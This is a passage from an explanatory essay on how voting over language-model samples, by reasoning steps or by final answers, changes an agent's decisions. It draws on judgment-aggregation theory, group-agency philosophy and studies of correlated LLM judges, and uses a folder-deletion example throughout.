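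They prove that for any finite group, a vote on premises can do at least as well as a vote on the outcome. In the proof, voters imitate an outcome vote on a premise ballot by agreeing on one combination of premises that leads to "yes" and one that leads to "no". Everyone who would have voted "yes" on the outcome endorses the first combination, and everyone else endorses the second. The premise votes then produce the same decision, and no voter gains by departing from the plan. The result holds for any connection rule and any supermajority short of unanimity.

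The premise vote can also do strictly better. In one example, three voters should accept a proposal if at least two of three premises are true. In 40% of cases, premises 1 and 3 are true, but each voter has a one-in-four chance of missing premise 1 and the same chance of missing premise 3. In all other cases, the voters see the truth. The best possible outcome vote is wrong 17.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an honest premise vote.

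In large groups this advantage almost always disappears, because strategic voters can correct an outcome vote that honest voters would get wrong. In the 60% case, voters who accept both premises could always vote "yes", and the others could vote "yes" 28% of the time. About 54% of votes would then be "yes" if the conclusion is true and at most 45% if it is false, so a large group would decide correctly.

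A programmer can get the effect of strategic voting by changing the threshold for accepting the conclusion. In the 60% case, 36% of samples answer "yes" when the conclusion is true, and at most 24% do when it is false. A program that accepts the conclusion when more than 30% of samples answer "yes" would almost always be right if the batch is large. The answer vote's accuracy is limited to 75% because the vote requires a majority, not because the answers contain too little information.

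This correction becomes impractical as premises are added. With ten premises and 60% competence, 0.6% of samples accept all ten if every premise is true, compared with 0.4% if one is false. A program would need roughly 20,000 samples to tell these rates apart with any confidence. The step vote needs far fewer because each premise still has 60% support if it is true and 40% if it is false.

De Clippel and Eliaz's theorem covers every connection rule, but with honest voters the form of the rule matters. Miyashita (2021), in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*, proves that the step vote accepts the conclusion whenever the answer vote does if and only if the rule has an "and" form. With an "or" form, the step vote rejects whenever the answer vote does. With other rules, the votes can disagree in either direction. Suppose an agent may act if at least two of three conditions hold.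 If one sample accepts conditions 1 and 2, a second accepts only 1, and a third accepts only 2, the step vote accepts and the answer vote rejects. If one accepts 1 and 3, a second accepts 2 and 3, and a third accepts only 3, the results are reversed. With such a rule, a designer can't assume that either vote is more cautious.

### Nine judges with the information of two

The jury theorem assumes that voters make errors independently, but different language models often make the same ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this overlap in a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and counted the most common human label as correct.

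For every pair of models, Kohli calculated how strongly their errors were correlated across items. With *k* judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. By this formula, even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

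The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. A simulation that kept each model's error rates and allowed for some items being harder, but made the votes independent, predicted about 94% for the panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their votes were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with a predicted 0.02%.

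Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of language problems and on a task that asks which of two responses is better. On all three, the nine judges were worth between 1.99 and 2.48 independent votes, and the best single model beat the panel. Changing the wording of the prompt or raising the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike, lowering $n_{\text{eff}}$ to 1.94 and accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or by error rates estimated from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the prediction.

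Some items are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people on them hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The models are also older than today's strongest, and newer ones might overlap either more or less.

Kohli's judges voted on final labels, so the study doesn't compare the answer vote with the step vote. But its results are a reason to doubt that a panel will get the advantage the step vote has in large groups. If verdicts on premises are as correlated as these labels, a panel of nine has about as much information as two or three independent voters, and in the 60% case the answer vote was more often right than the step vote in groups of that size.

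### Independent samples with the same mistake

Kohli's result can apply to samples from one model even though they are independent once the prompt is fixed, because they can still be strongly correlated across prompts. Suppose that a model judges a certain kind of premise correctly 90% of the time on half of its prompts and 30% of the time on the other half, so its average competence is 60%. On any one prompt, an error in one sample doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. But across all prompts, a wrong sample probably came from a hard prompt, so the next sample from that prompt is likely to be wrong too.

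The correlation between two samples' errors across these prompts is 0.375, close to the figure for Kohli's panel. By the same formula, nine samples would be equivalent to 2.25 independent votes. A majority of 101 samples would be right on nearly all the easy prompts and almost none of the hard ones, which is 50% overall. The jury theorem with a uniform competence of 60% predicts 98%.

This removes the step vote's guarantee. Suppose that each premise in the two-premise case is easy or hard in this way, independently of the other. In a very large batch, the step vote is right 62.5% of the time and the answer vote 68.75%, compared with 68% for a single sample. The answer vote beats the step vote only when both premises are false and hard, because 49% of samples then accept both, just short of a majority. If competence on hard premises were 29% instead of 30%, that share would exceed one half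 and the two votes would be equally accurate. Neither vote is reliably better once competence falls below one half on some prompts, as Bahuguna's study of GPQA Diamond suggests it often does on hard questions.

Agreement among samples doesn't show which kind of prompt the system has received. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that a large group of independent, competent advisers is almost certainly right when it is unanimous. But that calculation must use the advisers' competence on the question at hand, and a designer who instead uses an average over many questions will trust unanimity too much.

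### When most samples share a false premise

Suppose the user authorised deleting the folder, but the backup skipped it. The backup program's log reads "completed", so 70% of samples wrongly conclude that a copy exists. The request is ambiguous, and 60% of samples correctly find that it covers the folder. In a large batch, majorities accept both premises, so the step vote favours deleting the only copy. If the two judgments are independent, only 42% of samples accept both premises, so the answer vote favours keeping the folder.

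The answer vote is right here because two mistakes cancel out. Many samples that were wrong about the backup were also wrong about the authorisation, and so correctly answered "no". Only 18% of all samples rejected the deletion for the right reason, that it was authorised but irreversible. The step vote corrected the minority's mistake about the authorisation but kept the majority's mistake about the backup, so the mistakes no longer cancelled out and it wrongly approved the deletion.

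This protection is weak, since it depends on the samples being bad at the other premise. If 80% of them had understood the request, 56% would have accepted both premises, and both votes would have deleted the folder. In general, let *b* be the share of samples that accept the false premise and *a* the share that accept the true one. If the judgments are independent and *b* is above one half, the answer vote avoids the step vote's mistake in a large batch only when

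$$\frac{1}{2} < a < \frac{1}{2b}$$

A better model, with a higher *a*, can therefore turn a right answer vote into a wrong one.

The step vote at least shows which claims the decision depends on. A program that checks the backup's contents before deleting anything can correct the false claim, no matter how many samples accepted it.

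## What the combined system is committed to

A group that keeps making decisions, unlike one that votes once and disbands, has to answer for its reasons, because its earlier decisions bear on its later ones. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives the example of a political party that sets its policy by majority vote. In March it promises not to raise taxes, and in June it promises to spend more on defence. In September the members vote on whether to spend more in other areas.

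| | Raise taxes | More for defence | More for other areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | No |
| Member B | No | No | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member has a workable budget. Member A would pay for defence by cutting other spending, B would pay for other spending by cutting defence, and C would raise taxes. Together they promise to spend more on everything without raising any money. This is the discursive dilemma with the votes spread over six months, and it arises even though the members never voted on premises and a conclusion together.

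### Why a group has to collectivise reason

According to Pettit, any group that deliberates about a shared purpose will run into such cases. As its judgments about how to pursue that purpose accumulate, it will eventually face a new issue on which only one verdict fits its past judgments, while most members favour another. A group that lets the contradiction stand can't pursue its purpose effectively, since some of its actions will work against others. It will also lose influence over its members and the respect of outsiders. Pettit concludes that the group has to "collectivise reason", that is, make its judgments consistent as a group instead of relying on each member to be consistent separately.

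The party could do this by breaking its promise on taxes. But nobody would take seriously a group that always dropped its past commitments to suit the latest vote. Pettit therefore expects past judgments usually to serve as premises, as they would in a step vote.

Part of this argument applies to software, since an agent whose records list a folder as both needed and safe to delete will undo its own work. The point about keeping members doesn't apply, because samples have no membership to give up, although users can stop relying on the agent.

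Pettit also argues that a group that collectivises reason is an agent, and even a person of a limited kind, because others can hold it to its word. Critics can fairly accuse a political party of incoherence when its policies conflict, but not the public when an opinion poll finds majorities for lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending elsewhere, because the public has no means of keeping its majorities consistent. A system that takes a separate answer vote on each question resembles the poll, while one that records its verdicts and checks new ones against them is closer to the party.

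### Is a group more than its members and a procedure?

Pettit argues that a group's intention can't be a summary of its members' intentions. His example is the three workers who vote on giving up a pay rise for a safety device. Once they have voted on the premises, the chair can announce that the group intends to give up the money, although at that moment no member intends it. Pettit is replying to an older view that talk of a group's beliefs is only shorthand. He quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that to say the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are determined to resist it.

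List and Pettit developed this argument in *Group Agency* (2011), drawing on the impossibility theorem and its successors. List (2021) explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that the members' attitudes can jointly determine all of the group's attitudes. But the group's attitude on one issue is not, in general, a function of the members' attitudes on that issue alone.

Suppose that samples 2 and 3 in the folder example had each rejected both premises. The samples would still be two to one against the deletion, but voting on the steps would now lead the system to keep the folder. The votes on the deletion alone therefore don't determine what the system will do.

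List says he has no such theorem for AI systems in general, because a machine's attitudes do not consist of any person's attitudes. But the theorem applies directly to a system that votes over samples, because its verdicts come from its samples' verdicts.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes a more careful version of the shorthand view than Quinton's. In this version, held by the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, each member intends to support whatever the agreed procedure selects. On this account, every worker does intend to give up the money once the votes are in, and the explanation needs no separate group intention. Ludwig adds that a committee's "mind" can be nearly empty, so a committee can decide without a full set of consistent reasons.

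List replies that social scientists can't do without group agents. Economists explain what firms do, and scholars of international relations explain what states do, by treating them as agents with goals. He argues that if we can't explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act accordingly. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) calls his the most systematic recent account of collective agency. A single vote on answers hardly meets his definition, because no beliefs remain after it. A system with a log, standing instructions and tools comes closer.

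The shorthand view is more plausible for samples than for firms, because a program can save every sample and the vote-counting code, which lets an engineer explain any decision without mentioning a collective agent. Both sides still agree that the members' judgment sets and the procedure together produce the decision, so an engineer needs to know the judgment sets and the procedure to predict it.

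#### Asking the system what it thinks

Flanagan (2018) points to a difference between people and groups. We can learn a person's attitude by asking them, without knowing what caused it. A group can't testify about itself this way, so we can identify its attitude only through whatever determines it.

The same problem arises if a user asks the folder system why it deleted the folder and the program draws a new sample to reply. If the three judgment sets in the example are equally likely and the prompt doesn't include the record of the vote, the new sample will conclude two times out of three that the folder should not be deleted. Its reply is evidence about the model, but not about how the system reached its decision.

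#### Two meanings of "and"

Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, observes that under a step vote, only a minority of the members draw the final inference themselves. In the folder example, only sample 1 infers the deletion from the two premises, and the group's inference comes from the voting procedure.

Porello keeps the majority's verdicts consistent by changing the logic. His system has two kinds of "and". The group accepts $P \otimes Q$ if one majority supports P and another, possibly different, majority supports Q. It accepts $P \mathbin{\&} Q$ only if a single majority supports both. The folder samples support the first but not the second, which is not a contradiction in this logic. The programmer must still decide which "and" the deletion rule uses. The agent deletes the folder if the rule uses $\otimes$ and keeps it if the rule uses $\&$, so the new logic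 makes the choice between the two votes explicit but doesn't settle it.

### How later courts read a divided decision

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses the US Supreme Court, whose decisions guide later courts, as a test case for the debate. In *Tidewater* (1949), five justices upheld a law that let residents of Washington, DC, sue citizens of the states in federal court, but on two different grounds, neither of which had a majority. Lawyers accept that the law is valid, but the Court never clearly explained why.

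According to the study, if the Court had a mind of its own, later judges would give its stated grounds as much authority as the holding they support. If the Court is only a set of justices and a voting rule, the holding that a majority supported should carry more weight than the grounds.

A language model search, checked by hand, and an existing catalogue of cases yielded 16 decisions of this kind, 14 of which had usable citation data. Another language model then classified each later citation as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the holding with majority support scored better than the main opinion's ground in nine cases, worse in three and the same in two. The median difference was small, at 0.034 (p ≈ 0.04). The holding scored better than the concurring opinion's ground in eleven cases, worse in two and the same in one. It scored better than both grounds in only seven of the 14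 cases, and the joint test was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.073).

The study presents these results as evidence against group minds, but the evidence is weak. The sample is small, and the Court decided all these cases by counting votes on the outcome, so it hadn't collectivised reason in Pettit's sense. Later judges may also simply be following a convention that only statements with majority support are binding, and that convention would itself determine what the Court is committed to.

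Legal scholars report that *Tidewater* caused confusion, with some later courts following the votes on the issues and others following the outcome. Programs that read an AI system's output could conflict in the same way if one acts on the final answer and another on the recorded steps.

### What a system inherits from its model

Switching from a vote on final answers to a vote on reasoning steps makes the agent delete a folder that two of its three samples would keep, even though the model and the samples are unchanged.

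The combined system can even approve an action that no single sample approves. Suppose that an action requires three conditions, and that each sample rejects exactly one of them, with each condition equally likely to be rejected. A step vote then approves the action 22% of the time with three samples, 63% with eleven and more than 99% with 101. A safety test that recorded the answers of thousands of single samples would show no approvals.

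In one sense, the system still has its model's goal. All three folder samples apply the rule that files should be deleted only when deletion is authorised and reversible. The step vote applies the same rule and differs only in its judgment of the facts. But an observer who compared the system's actions with the answers of single samples could easily conclude that the system was more willing to delete files than its model was.

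A system also may not inherit the model's verdicts and reasons together. With the three folder samples, an answer vote gives the most common verdict but no reasons. A step vote gives the verdict and findings of sample 1, although the other two samples reject the deletion. If each "yes" finding requires all three samples to agree, the system keeps the folder, as most samples would, but bases this on a pair of findings that no sample made. Only keeping one sample's full set of findings and its verdict guarantees that the verdict comes with the reasons a sample gave for it, and this method ignores the other samples.

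A test of single samples can also miss differences between models. Two models might each approve a deletion in 40% of samples. The first rejects both premises in the other 60%, while the second rejects only the authorisation premise in 30% and only the reversibility premise in 30%. A test that records only final answers gives both models the same score. But in a large batch, a step vote forbids the deletion for the first model, where each premise has 40% support, and allows it for the second, where each has 70%. To predict what the system will do, the tester has to record every sample's verdict on every premise or test the whole system.

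#### Research on collective goals

These are calculations about constructed cases. Recent research on collective agency in AI has studied related questions but not votes over connected judgments. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, start from the worry that several simple AI agents could inadvertently form a larger agent with goals that none of them has. They regard a group as one agent if treating it as one successfully predicts its behaviour.

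Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of the actor-critic method, in which an AI system learns by trial and error using two parts. The critic tries to predict the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part directly aims to maximise the true reward, but they prove that, in a simple one-step version, the pair behaves like a single agent that does.

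They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. After changing the citizens' preferences, they tested whether a model of each country as a single agent could predict the new pollution levels. The baseline prediction was no change. When countries used the median vote, the single-agent model's error was 89% lower than the baseline's. It was 95% lower under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9% higher than the baseline's.

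A system that keeps one random sample works like this last method. Each decision may be coherent, but a series of them need not look like one agent's work. However, the simulated citizens voted on a single number, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where verdicts on several issues can contradict one another.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a limit on when collective agents can emerge. In their framework, a non-trivial agent must behave differently when the rest of its situation works differently. A group whose members all have fixed policies can't be such an agent if the description of the group preserves all the information it acts on. A frozen model with a fixed voting rule is a group of this kind. By this standard, neither the voting system nor the frozen model itself is a non-trivial agent, but that doesn't show that the two behave alike.

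*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports that getting interacting language model agents to consider one another's thinking can move a group from disorder to stable behaviour with aligned goals, but adds that more work is needed to establish when this happens. Separately drawn samples can't consider one another's thinking, so any unity among them has to come from their shared model and prompt or from the procedure.

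### The power to frame the question

List argues that people may bear responsibility for what an AI system does if they operated, authorised or designed it. Designing the combined system includes choosing the questions and how to combine the samples' verdicts.

Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines the chair of a central bank's board who wants the board to predict inflation, though most members don't expect it. The chair replaces that question on the agenda with two others.

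| | Will the economy grow? | If it grows, will prices rise? | Will prices rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board now accepts that the economy will grow and that growth will raise prices, which together imply inflation. A programmer could make the same change to the folder system by accident. Suppose the claim that the deletion is reversible would not win a majority of samples. The program could instead hold votes on whether a backup exists and whether, if one does, the agent could restore the folder from it. Both claims might win a majority, and together they imply that the deletion is reversible.

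The framing can matter even when every version of the agenda allows the same decisions. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, adapt the German parliament's 1991 debate about moving from Bonn to Berlin. In their example, a committee of three decides whether to move the parliament, the government or both.

| | Move parliament | Move government | Keep them in the same city | Move both |
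|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Any two of the first three columns determine the rest, so any two can serve as the premises. A step vote on the parliament and the government moves both. A step vote on the parliament and on keeping the two together moves only the parliament, and one on the government and on keeping them together moves only the government. Cariani and colleagues see no reason to prefer one of these framings. They show that a rule whose results don't depend on the framing, and which always gives a verdict on every question, must generally treat members unequally, though a rule that may leave questions open can avoid this.

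Dietrich reaches a similarly negative result from two conditions. The first is issuewise independence, which stops an agenda setter from reversing a verdict by adding or removing other questions. The second is that the group must respect any view all its members share, including views their verdicts only imply. The second condition requires the group to always adopt some member's complete judgment set. For almost every agenda, only a dictatorship meets both conditions. A system that picks the most common set among its samples meets the second but not the first, so extra questions can still change its decision.

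The decision can also depend on whether a rule uses "and" or "or", even if the two wordings are logically equivalent. Suppose three of five samples classify deleting a folder as authorised and three classify it as reversible. The program accepts a claim only if at least four samples support it, and treats every other claim as false. If the rule is "delete if the deletion is authorised and reversible", neither condition passes and the agent keeps the folder. If the rule is "keep the folder if the deletion is unauthorised or irreversible, and otherwise delete it", neither condition passes and the agent deletes the folder. With a simple majority vote, both wordings would lead to deletion.

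Wording can also affect which procedure people prefer. In two experiments, Bonnefon (2010) found that describing the same kind of problem in positive or negative terms could reverse participants' preference, and so change the collective judgment they endorsed. Designers may be affected in the same way, although the experiments did not involve AI systems.

### Conclusions stored in memory

An agent that works on a long task often stores its conclusions in a log and rereads them later. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, point out that a language model by itself keeps no record from one call to the next, so it can take an earlier commitment into account only if the user or a program puts that commitment back into the prompt. If the log is incomplete or its meaning has changed, the agent may lose or reverse earlier decisions. On this argument, an agent's commitments depend on its model,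 its log and the program that edits the log.

Stored conclusions can turn an answer vote into a step vote. Suppose an agent takes an answer vote on each question separately. On Monday it asks whether the user authorised deleting a folder, and two of three samples say yes. On Tuesday it asks whether there is a good backup, and again two of three say yes. The agent stores both conclusions, and the program includes them in the prompt on Wednesday, when the agent asks whether it may delete the folder. If the new samples treat the stored conclusions as settled, nearly all will say yes, whereas most would have said no without them.

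The programmer chose to vote on answers, but the earlier verdicts became premises for later votes once they were logged. The agent resembles Pettit's party, but it avoids the contradiction because its new voters have read the earlier verdicts. No published experiment appears to test this with voted conclusions. Real samples might question a stored finding instead of accepting it, especially if the prompt also contains the original evidence.

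A log can also make weak findings look certain. Pettit notes that group agents of the kind he describes record judgments as yes or no, without degrees of belief. If an agent does the same, a finding that passed by 51 votes to 50 looks the same as a unanimous one. If five stored findings each have an independent 60% chance of being true, all five are true only about 8% of the time, but the log would present them all to a later sample as facts. Saving the vote counts would let the program reopen a finding that passed narrowly before taking an irreversible action. Saving each sample's complete judgment set would also show whether the samples that supported one finding had supported the others.

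How much an agent should store depends partly on whether it has to explain itself. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) contrasts two views of collective decisions. On one view, a group should decide only what to do and leave the reasons to its members. Legislators can agree to protect a natural habitat even if some value its beauty and others its scientific importance, and choosing an official reason might divide them. On the other view, a group should also decide on its reasons, so that it can justify its actions and stay coherent over time.

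The case for leaving reasons open is weaker for an agent than for a group of people, because an official reason can't offend samples, and later steps often depend on why an earlier decision was made. If the log records only that the agent kept the folder, a later sample lacks the information to choose between making a backup and asking the user for permission.
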